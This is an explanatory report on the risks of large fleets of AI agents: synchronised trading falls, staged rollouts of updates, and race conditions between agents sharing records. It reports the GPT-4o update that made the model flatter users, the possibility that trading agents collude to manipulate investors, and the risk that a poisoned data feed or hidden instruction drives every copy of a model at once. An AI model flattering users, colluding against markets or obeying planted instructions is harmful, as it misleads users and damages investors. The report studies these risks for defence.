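Financial regulators worry that language-model agents could also cause a crash. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). She feared that they would all react to a shock in the same way before anyone could intervene. In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could also collude and make it harder for others to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both were warning about what could happen, not reporting measurements.

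Collusion would be a different kind of problem from Knight's, because the agents would be working as intended, and an alarm that looks for errors might miss it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) covers research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In principle, the speculators could buy first, wait for these investors to push the price up, and then sell to them. In earlier simulations with Yan Ji, Dou and Goldstein found that simple learning algorithms could, without communicating, come to trade as if they had agreed to limit competition.

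The most detailed study of speed is Kohli's simulation of AI investment advisers. Automatic selling rules, rather than the choice of model, drove its market-wide falls. Kohli compared agents that check every client's risk daily and trade at once with older automated advisers with the same investment views that review each client monthly, on staggered dates. The agents caused worst five-day falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older advisers did. The comparison isolates the effect of fast, simultaneous action fairly well, but the estimates are rough. At a 5% share of the market, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79, from only three runs.

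Harm also grew with the number of agents, though less than proportionally. The worst falls that agents caused were 0.62% of the market's value when agents managed 1% of it, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The market's ordinary volatility barely rose, from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15%. A supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the danger, just as the retailer would by looking only at the average number of errors a day.

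Kohli also replayed real crises with agents added. With 10% of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, compared with a fall of about 40% without them. In 2008 they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early in a long decline and bought back before the bottom. So the agents did the most damage when prices fell quickly.

When the price falls, agents sell, and their selling lowers the price further. If each 1% fall leads to another of κ%, the total fall is the original times 1/(1 − κ), the same formula as for errors that cause further errors. In Kohli's main model κ stays small, because each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. When Kohli instead assumed that price moves in proportion to sales and that every agent used the selling rules, the worst falls rose from about 3% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market grew from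 5% to 20%. The danger from such a fleet therefore depends heavily on how much each sale moves the price.

Some of the remedies, such as spreading trades over several days and giving agents different thresholds for selling, worked better together. Kohli combined them with a cap that limits the agents' daily trading once it passes a set share of the market's volume. The combination cut the worst falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients, and by 59% to 70% when Kohli varied the assumptions in 14 ways. Slower and more varied selling reduced the share of days on which the cap came into force from about 15%, when it was used alone, to 0.7%.

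The best remedy depended on the rule that made agents sell. When agents sold in response to volatile prices, giving them different thresholds cut the worst falls by 65%, while slowing their trading cut them by 19%. Every agent sees the same volatility, and trading slowly doesn't change that signal. When agents sold after a client had lost a certain amount, slower trading cut the falls by 34%, while the effect of different thresholds was indistinguishable from zero. Clients' portfolios differ, so agents following this rule already sell at different times.

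Nagaraj and Lee argue mathematically for a cap that applies before any trade happens. A poisoned data feed, or a hidden instruction that works on every copy of a model, could make all the agents act at once, so an attack becomes more rewarding as more agents run on the same model. They recommend a hard limit on agents' total orders, limits on each agent's authority, and a switch that stops synchronised trading. Their argument doesn't rest on data from real attacks.

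Kohli's results, like those of Ross and colleagues, come from simulated markets. Kohli notes that large-scale data on agents' real trades don't yet exist, although 22% of 938 US investors in a March 2026 survey said they used AI to help with portfolio decisions.

When the data arrive, Kohli suggests watching the agents' total buying and selling. An index combining that total with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices predicted later falls in 80 simulated economies held back for testing, explaining 56% of the variation. A measure of how many agents relied on the same provider explained none. No single investment firm can calculate such a total, because it would need its competitors' trades. The retailer's task is easier because it owns the whole fleet and can add up its refunds every minute.

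## Releasing updates to a whole fleet

Some faults that affect a whole fleet at once come from the operator's own updates to the agent. An update reaches every copy, whereas a bad delivery file affects only the copies that read it, and a deceptively worded message affects only the copies that receive it.

An update to an agent can change its weights, prompt, permissions or tools. New weights can shift the model's behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to alter. A new prompt, the standing instructions that each copy loads, may differ from the old one by a single sentence. A new permission lets copies do something they couldn't do before, such as closing accounts, and a new tool changes what happens when they act. The best-documented case of an update failing everywhere at once began with a small change, the kind an operator may be tempted to send straight to the whole fleet.

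### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever*. CrowdStrike published a timeline in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and a fuller explanation in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

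The sensor compares activity on a machine with patterns in files that CrowdStrike sends out. In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

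Several layers of CrowdStrike's testing missed the mismatch because none covered the case that exposed it. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The new type passed a stress test in March, and the first four patterns that used it worked normally on customers' machines. A separate program that checked each new file before release was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it approved the faulty file. The retailer could make the same mistake by adding a field to its refund tool that every test case leaves blank.

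CrowdStrike already released its sensor software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company didn't stage the pattern files, which it classed as configuration data and designed for quick responses to new threats. Customers who had stayed behind still received the file if their version dated from February or later. A new prompt for an agent also isn't code in the usual sense, so a company could easily leave prompts out of its release procedure.

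CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. On average, about 109,000 machines received it each minute. The withdrawal protected machines that connected later but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. The sensor loads early in Windows' start-up to catch malicious programs that also start early, so an affected machine could crash again before it could fetch a correction. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. If that took 15 minutes a machine, 8.5 million machines would need about 2.1 million hours of work. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

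CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began testing every field with specific values. It also began releasing each pattern file to a small group first and then to successively wider "rings". After each step, the company waits and checks for crashes, false alarms and slow machines, so it can withdraw a faulty file before the next ring receives it. Customers gained more control over when the files reach them.

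A staged release would have helped a great deal here because the fault was easy to see. A machine with the bad file crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of notification, so a trial on a few hundred machines would have revealed it. Most faults in an agent would be less obvious, so the size and length of the trial would matter more.

### How long a trial needs to run

In a staged rollout, the operator gives the update to a small part of the fleet and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If the retailer starts with 1% of its fleet, 100 copies run the new version and take about 10,000 actions a day. By the rule of three, a fault that spoils one action in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 actions, which the trial group completes in about seven hours.

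The whole fleet would take 3,000 actions in a little over four minutes, so a full release would reveal the fault much sooner. But the trial limits the harm done while people respond. If the retailer takes an hour to notice the first error, decide what to do and withdraw the update, the whole fleet would make about 42 more errors in that time, while the trial group would probably make none.

| Share of the fleet | Actions a day | Fault rate that a clean day rules out, with 95% confidence | Errors in an hour if one action in ten goes wrong |
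|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Above 1 in 3,300 | 42 |
| 10% | 100,000 | Above 1 in 33,000 | 420 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | Above 1 in 330,000 | 4,200 |

Based on the table, after a clean day, a stage ten times as large should make at most 30 errors a day, which one person can repair. The retailer can therefore expand tenfold after each clean day and reach the whole fleet on the third day. Jumping straight from 1% to 100% would risk up to 300 errors on the first day at full scale.

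As in testing before release, these limits are weaker if errors go unnoticed or the trial work is unrepresentative. For instance, a seven-hour trial that starts at midnight will miss customers' afternoon requests, so a full day is a sensible minimum.

The retailer also needs a rule for when to withdraw an update, because the old version makes errors too. At the ordinary rate of one serious error in 100,000 actions, a trial group with no new fault has about a 10% chance of making at least one in a day. Withdrawing the update after a single error would therefore reject about one good update in ten, while waiting for a second error would reject only about one in 200. Waiting for a second error also means that real faults take longer to detect. If a fault spoils one action in 1,000, the trial group needs about 4,700 actions, or 11 hours, to have a 95% chance of the fault appearing twice.

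Faults that look like ordinary trouble take much longer to find. Suppose 1% of actions normally lead to a complaint, and the fault raises that to 1.1%. The trial group would receive about 110 complaints a day instead of 100, but the count normally varies by about 10 from day to day. To be 95% sure of catching the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the retailer would need about 110,000 actions, or 11 days. It should compare the trial copies with the rest of the fleet over the same period, since a storm that delays parcels would raise complaints for both. Counting something specific to the change helps much more. If the update concerns refunds, the retailer could check every refund in the trial group against the original payment.

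### Putting the old version back

A trial is useful only if the retailer can quickly undo the update, which is called a rollback. Rolling back an agent takes more than restoring the old prompt. A copy in the middle of a conversation has already loaded the new instructions and may keep following them until its session ends, so the retailer has to restart those sessions. Notes that the faulty copies wrote can still mislead copies on the old version. If the prompt, the model and the tools changed together, the retailer should restore them together, because nobody has tested the old prompt with the new tool.

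CrowdStrike's fault disabled the machines that needed the correction. The same could happen to an agent fleet if each copy fetched its instructions through a tool that the update had just broken. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the system that delivers instructions separate from anything an update can change, and by practising a rollback on a working fleet. A rollback can make things worse, as Knight Capital's engineers found out during a crisis when removing the new code started the old function on seven more servers.

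An update also gets harder to roll back the longer it has been in place, because later changes come to depend on it. Microsoft had this problem in November 2026, when an update from July caused a long outage.

### Faults that a trial can miss

On 12 November 2026 many customers lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to other Microsoft 365 services for almost a day. In its final post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect on the servers that route traffic to Exchange Online. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the July update that introduced the defect had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The tests had focused on machines with fewer processor cores, but the defect was worse on machines with more.

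Three conditions then coincided. Planned maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Microsoft Teams traffic had moved to the same group of servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft describes this combination as within normal operating limits. The defect made overloaded servers stop responding, and the system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Constantin reports from the preliminary findings that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. With 80% gone, each remaining server faces about five times its usual traffic. When servers came back, the waiting requests immediately overwhelmed them.

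Microsoft's usual ways of reversing a change didn't work quickly on one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. The impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report.

No trial at ordinary load would have exposed that defect, however long it ran. The retailer could have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a new prompt makes each copy check stock levels twice as often, and the stock service can handle one and a half times its normal traffic. With 1% of the fleet on the new prompt, traffic rises by 1% and nobody notices. The service starts to fail once more than half the fleet has it. The retailer can catch this kind of fault early by measuring how many requests each trial copy makes and multiplying by the size of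 the fleet.

Errors that spread between copies can stay hidden for a similar reason. Suppose a new prompt makes copies more likely to imitate exceptions they read about in shared notes, so that each error would cause 1.2 more if the whole fleet had the prompt. In a random 1% trial, only one reader in 100 has the new prompt, so each error causes only about 0.012 more in this way, and the errors die out. Each error causes more than one other only when over about 83% of the fleet has the update, which is late in the rollout. A trial on 100 copies that mostly read one another's notes, such as all those serving one region, would reveal the problem while it was still small.

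A trial group can also harm the copies outside it. On 13 November 2026 a network failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the FAA first identified two possible sources, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where its contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The failure destabilised 17 of the FAA's 22 control centres for high-altitude traffic. *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router that flooded the network with messages. The head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise objected that the company's device had worked as L3Harris configured it. On either account, equipment at a few sites disrupted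 most of the country because all the sites shared a network. The retailer's 100 trial copies could likewise disrupt the other 9,900 if they could write to a database those copies rely on.

*Changes by the model's provider.* A retailer that rents its model doesn't control every update. The provider may change the model without changing its name, and the retailer's whole fleet then changes before the retailer has tested it. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed, dated version, which prevents this until the provider retires that version. The retailer can also run the same few hundred test cases every day and look for a change in the results. With 300 cases, it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the change made 1% of such cases fail.

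A faulty update can please the people who use it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused no crash, but it made the model, which ran ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company explained how it came to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

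The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new model with those of other users. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

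A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the test measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. Most of the delay came before OpenAI decided to act, because it took about two days of full use to recognise the fault.

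OpenAI said it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even small changes in future, to test for sycophancy before release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to trying new versions early.

A customer-service agent could fail in much the same way. Suppose an update made the retailer's copies approve 5% more refunds. Customers would rate the service more highly and complain less, while the fleet paid out 4,500 extra refunds a day. The trial group would approve about 45 more a day than its usual 900, and that increase would take around five days to stand out from ordinary variation. To notice it, the retailer would have to track the number of refunds as well as customer satisfaction. It should also have experienced staff read some of the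 trial group's conversations, because people may notice a problem that nobody has thought to measure.

### When waiting is dangerous

Staging delays good updates as well as bad ones. If an update closes a security hole, every copy that hasn't received it stays exposed. This became pressing in the autumn of 2026, because companies were hurrying to fix thousands of software vulnerabilities that AI models had found within a few months. After a series of large outages in November, some officials and engineers suspected that the rushed fixes had caused them.

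The table gives the causes that the organisations themselves stated. These come from Microsoft's report and from statements reported in EconoTimes, by Ryan, and in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause | Link to hurried security patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft | Hidden defect from a July update, exposed by heavy load | None stated |
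| 13 | FAA | Incompatible routers, according to L3Harris (disputed) | None stated |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting its internal hardware | None stated |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Planned maintenance | Yes, according to the Director of National Intelligence |

The link between patching and an outage is clearest at the NSA. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. This fits the agency's own account, since patching is a kind of maintenance. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Clayton also tied the wider series of outages to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. The statements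 in the table don't support that explanation for the other four outages. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", and the defect behind it was months old by the time of the PHP alert.

The number of outages is weak evidence too. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, cites figures from Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems. Downdetector received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer Walker interviewed, said the outages were cascading failures of a kind that is decades old and has nothing to do with AI writing code. Still, at least three of the five cases in the table involved a change to a working system, which is a reason to release updates carefully whether or not haste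 was the cause.

How much care a patch needs depends on how much harm the flaw it fixes is doing and how likely the patch is to be faulty. Suppose fraudsters have found a wording that makes copies of the retailer's agent issue wrong refunds. Releasing the patch to 1% of the fleet for a day and then to 10% for another day leaves most copies exposed for two days. But if the patch is faulty, spoils one action in ten and takes an hour to stop, releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 4,100 more errors than releasing it to 1%.

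| Wrong refunds a day before the patch | Extra wrong refunds during a two-day rollout | Staging does less harm if the chance of a bad patch is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 3,780 | 92% |

With 20 wrong refunds a day, the retailer should take the two days unless it is very sure of the patch. With 2,000 a day, it should run a much shorter trial instead. A fault that spoils one action in ten should show up within about 30 actions, which takes the trial group about four minutes. A one-hour trial would allow about 80 extra wrong refunds, but it would do less harm than an immediate full release if more than 2% of hurried patches were that bad. It would miss subtler faults, which the retailer could look for after the full release.

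Developers of public software have an extra reason to release updates quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's finding that attackers use language models to study security patches and work out which flaw each one closes. The first stage of a public release can therefore show attackers how to harm everyone who hasn't yet received the patch. The retailer's prompt isn't public, so its trial reveals less to attackers.

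The retailer can also reduce its exposure without rushing the patch by temporarily having human staff handle the kind of refund the fraudsters request, if there are few enough of these requests. Someone also has to decide which updates are urgent. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine one for gathering data on possible new kinds of attack, and it went to everyone at once because all files of its type did. A company that wants a fast route for emergencies should require a named person to approve each use of it, and should still test each urgent update in a trial of an hour or so.

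## Preventing conflicts between agents that share files, data and accounts

A fleet can do damage even after an update passes every trial, because two copies may work on the same thing at once. Many such conflicts are race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of several simultaneous actions finishes first. The example fleet could run into four kinds of conflict even if every copy followed its instructions.

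*Two copies of an agent refund the same order.* A customer reports a missing parcel by chat and by email, and a different copy answers each message. Each copy looks up the order, sees no refund on it and pays out $60.

*One copy overwrites another's edit.* One copy changes a customer's phone number while another changes the delivery address. Each saves the whole record as it first read it, plus its own change. The copy that changed the address saves second and puts the old phone number back.

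*Two copies deadlock, each waiting forever for the other.* One copy is moving a gift card from account A to account B while another is moving an order from B to A. Each reserves the account it is moving from, then waits for the account the other has reserved.

*Two copies undo each other's work.* One copy, told to save postage, combines two orders into one parcel. Another, told to ship quickly, splits them again, and the first recombines them. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of the network company Cisco gives an invented example in which one agent keeps adding computing capacity and another keeps removing it. He points out that an agent can't easily tell whether another agent's change was a mistake or a decision.

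### The gap between reading and writing

Ordinary programs that share data have always had these problems. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problems are worse for agents because a model thinks for seconds or minutes between reading something and acting on it, while a tool call takes milliseconds. Anything the agent has read can change while it thinks.

Suppose other writes to a record arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. If an agent writes to the record t minutes after reading it, the chance that at least one other write lands in between is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 9.5% for a copy that takes 60 seconds and about 0.002% for a program that takes 10 milliseconds. If the fleet takes 10,000 actions a day on records this busy, about 950 will collide with another write. The program would have about one collision every six days at the same volume.

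In a large fleet, edits collide even on records that rarely change. If other writes to a typical customer record arrive only once a month, one will fall within a 60-second gap about once in 43,000 edits. The retailer's copies make 900,000 edits a day, so about 21 would collide. The real number is probably higher, because one event often sends two copies to the same record, as with the customer who wrote in twice. Many collisions do no harm, but even a few harmful ones would matter, because the fleet in the original example makes only about ten serious errors a day.

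Giving each agent its own records to change doesn't prevent every conflict, because agents also read records that others are changing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two agents on a live system that managed many software services. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version, and the other had to make a test copy of one service. The copying agent read the service's version before the repair, and the repairing agent listed the services before the test copy existed. Both reported success, but the test copy was running the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the test copy would have had the right version.

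### The AWS outage of October 2025

A long gap can also break ordinary software, as it did at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and computers find it by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

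Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. On 19 October 2025 one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to keep retrying. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The first then overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check had passed long before. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted this very old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

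The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but knock-on failures in other services lasted until 2:20 p.m. AWS switched off both programs worldwide while it fixed the race condition and added protections against applying a wrong plan.

AWS made each address update as a single all-or-nothing step, so the updates themselves were sound. But the check that the plan was current came too early, and repeating it at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan. The Enactors went wrong only because of a rare delay, whereas an agent that checks an order, thinks for a minute and then issues a refund has a delay like that every time.

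### Protecting records and accounts

The software used to build agents may not prevent these conflicts. According to *S-Bus* (2026), three common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may write to shared text. The retailer would need different remedies for different kinds of shared work.

| Shared work | Remedy | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a customer's record | Version check before writing | Collisions are rare, and an edit is cheap to redo |
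| Moving an order between two accounts | Brief lock on both accounts | The two changes must happen together |
| Issuing a refund | Key that makes a repeat harmless | A duplicate costs money |
| Changing the stock count of a popular item | Single writer with a queue | Many copies change one number all day |
| Cancelling an order across warehouse, bank and courier | Compensating steps | No single database covers all three |
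| Rewriting the website's code | Separate workspaces, merged later | Copies of files are cheap, and tests can check the result |

With version checks, each record carries a number that goes up with every change. A write succeeds only if that number hasn't changed since the copy read the record. In the phone-number example, the database would reject the second save, and the copy that attempted it would read the record again and redo its edit.

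*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on a real database, with sixteen kinds of operation such as deleting a file or granting someone access. The check has to be part of the write. When the researchers forced another change between the two steps, a program that checked first and wrote afterwards made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program with no check.

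No unsafe writes got through in the tested conditions when the software around the model kept track of the record's version number, but 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model had to supply it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version.

In the same tests, the version check also blocked 80% of the cases where the intervening change was harmless, such as an update to an audit log. Checking the conditions that the action depends on blocked none of them. For a refund, those conditions might be that the order has not been refunded and the account is open. But someone has to think of every condition. All five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out of their conditions got through, including the deletion of a file that another record had just started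 to use.

When a copy's write is refused, the retailer's system should also tell the copy which condition failed and its current value. Zheng and colleagues tested agents whose writes had been blocked when no retry was safe. Agents told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated record, retried 48.2% of the time. Agents told which condition had failed, and its current value, retried 1.6% of the time. The models were small, so larger ones may do better, but a clear refusal message takes almost no effort to add.

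Version checks work badly on busy records. An agent that thinks for 60 seconds before writing needs an average of about 1.1 attempts if other writes arrive every ten minutes, but more than seven if they arrive every 30 seconds.

They can also miss a copy that reads a record and passes on its conclusion without writing anything. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent read a ticket and handed its decision to others, and the ticket then changed. The first agent made no write, so its reading was never checked. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) covers part of this problem by refusing a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. That requires a record of everything the agent read, which is hard to get. Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement from *S-Bus*, whose tracking missed 74% of reads in one coding workload.

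An agent that locks a record makes everyone else wait until it has finished. This prevents double refunds and lost edits, but it limits how often the record can change. If each agent holds the lock for a minute while it thinks, the record can change at most 60 times an hour, compared with 360,000 times for programs that hold it for 10 milliseconds.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried letting agents manage locks on a shared file of tasks. Some agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and others updated the file without a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Cursor said in a follow-up post that more prompting didn't help.

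Lyu and colleagues compared locks with version checks on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict with each other. Without any coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the two agents finished barely faster than if they had run one after the other. Version checks over whole tasks were slower than running the agents one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), because each conflict discarded all of an agent's work.

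The researchers' own system, CoAgent, fixes an order among the agents at the start. When an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and gave the right result in about 95 of 100 runs. In the rest, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered, an error rate that may be too high for issuing refunds.

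The retailer should probably not hold a lock while the model is running. The refund tool can then lock the order, check the condition again, write the change and release the lock, all within milliseconds. A tool that needs two accounts should always lock the lower-numbered one first, so that two copies can't each hold the account the other needs. Locks also need a time limit in case a copy crashes. But a slow copy may keep running after its lock has expired, as the delayed Enactor did, so the write still needs a version check.

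*Repeat-safe requests.* The reference number that makes a retried refund harmless must also be the same across copies of the agent. If each copy makes up its own number, two copies that refund the same parcel will send different numbers and the bank will pay twice. The refund tool should build the number from the order and the item, without using the model. A number based only on the order would block a legitimate refund for another item in that order, and one that included the time would let duplicates through.

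Keys work only if everyone uses them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a check that looked for a marker left by earlier requests missed changes that others had made without leaving a marker. A human clerk who issues refunds on a different screen would cause the same problem, so the tool should also check the order itself.

Some actions are harmless to repeat without any key. Lyu and colleagues distinguish writes that set a value from writes that build on the old one. Setting an address twice has the same result as setting it once, but taking $10 off a balance twice removes $20. Replacing "take $10 off" with "set the balance to $40" avoids the double subtraction, but it overwrites any change made to the balance in the meantime. Subtracting $10 with a key avoids both problems.

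*A single writer with a queue.* All copies send their requests to one program, the writer, which carries them out in order. If each request takes 10 milliseconds, the writer could handle the fleet's million daily actions in under three hours. If all 10,000 copies sent a request at once, the last would wait about 100 seconds. The writer should be an ordinary program, because a model that took a minute per request could handle only 1,440 a day.

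Requests in the queue can still be wrong. Two refunds for the same order will both go through unless the writer checks whether the order has already been refunded, and a request may be out of date by the time its turn comes. Everything also stops if the writer fails. AWS ran three Enactors to avoid that, which led to a race condition. The retailer could give each of several writers its own range of accounts, so that a failure stops only part of the work and no two writers touch the same account.

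*Compensating steps.* Cancelling an order may mean recalling the parcel, putting the item back in stock, refunding the card and emailing the customer. If the refund fails after the first two steps, the order is half cancelled. An undo prepared in advance for each step lets the agent reverse the completed ones. In Lyu and colleagues' system, every tool saves the information needed to reverse its action before acting, and has a separate script that restores the earlier state.

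Emails and payments cannot be undone this way. CoAgent holds them back until every agent earlier in the order has finished. The retailer could simply put the refund and the email last. Undoing can also cause conflicts, for instance if another copy has already sold the restocked item. Each undo therefore needs the same checks as an ordinary write, and a person should take over when an undo fails.

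### Separate workspaces and the evidence from coding

The usual approach with files is to give each agent its own copy and merge the results. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which agents with separate workspaces scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents sharing one and 57.2% for a single agent. Live systems, such as a payment service or a customer database, can't be copied and merged this way.

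Much of the trouble also appears when agents' changes are merged. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop's price service. One agent adds a cache, which stores recently used prices so that the service doesn't have to look them up again. Another adds a way to change many prices at once, which updates the database but not the cache. Each change works alone and the two merge without warning, but the service then shows customers old prices.

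Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark of 155 pairs of programming requests (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026). In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code, and their solutions will clash unless someone designs them together. In "complementary" pairs, the two solutions must fit a shared interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on the 85 pairs it attempted.

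| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Token cost on contradictory pairs, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
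| The same, with each other's request word for word | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Six other setups with open models showed the same gap. Across the arrangements in which agents worked at the same time, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs occurred because two pieces of code each passed their own tests but no merge could combine them. Having agents take turns recovers most of the loss with few extra tokens, but the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

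Agents that take turns can also overwrite earlier work. On contradictory pairs, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. Showing agents the history of edits raised overwrites from 15% to 30% across both kinds of pair. In the transcripts, agents appeared to compare earlier edits with their own request and treat them as failed attempts at it. An edit history should probably include the request behind each change.

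Success may fall further with more agents. In a test on 46 tasks in Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Agents that opened with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for those that didn't. The models were older than Opus 4.8.

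All these benchmarks choose tasks that are likely to collide, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often conflicts occur in ordinary work. When Xia and colleagues changed a function that an agent's code relied on, the combined code failed in 97% of runs. With 417 pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a widely used web framework, only one of 834 runs failed in this way. Human reviewers had probably removed most conflicts from those changes before accepting them, so the rate for agents working without review is unknown. An operator can measure it by running the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined.

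Anthropic studied larger groups in August 2026, giving 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Each agent had its own machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. The share of proposed changes that were merged into the main program fell as groups grew, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

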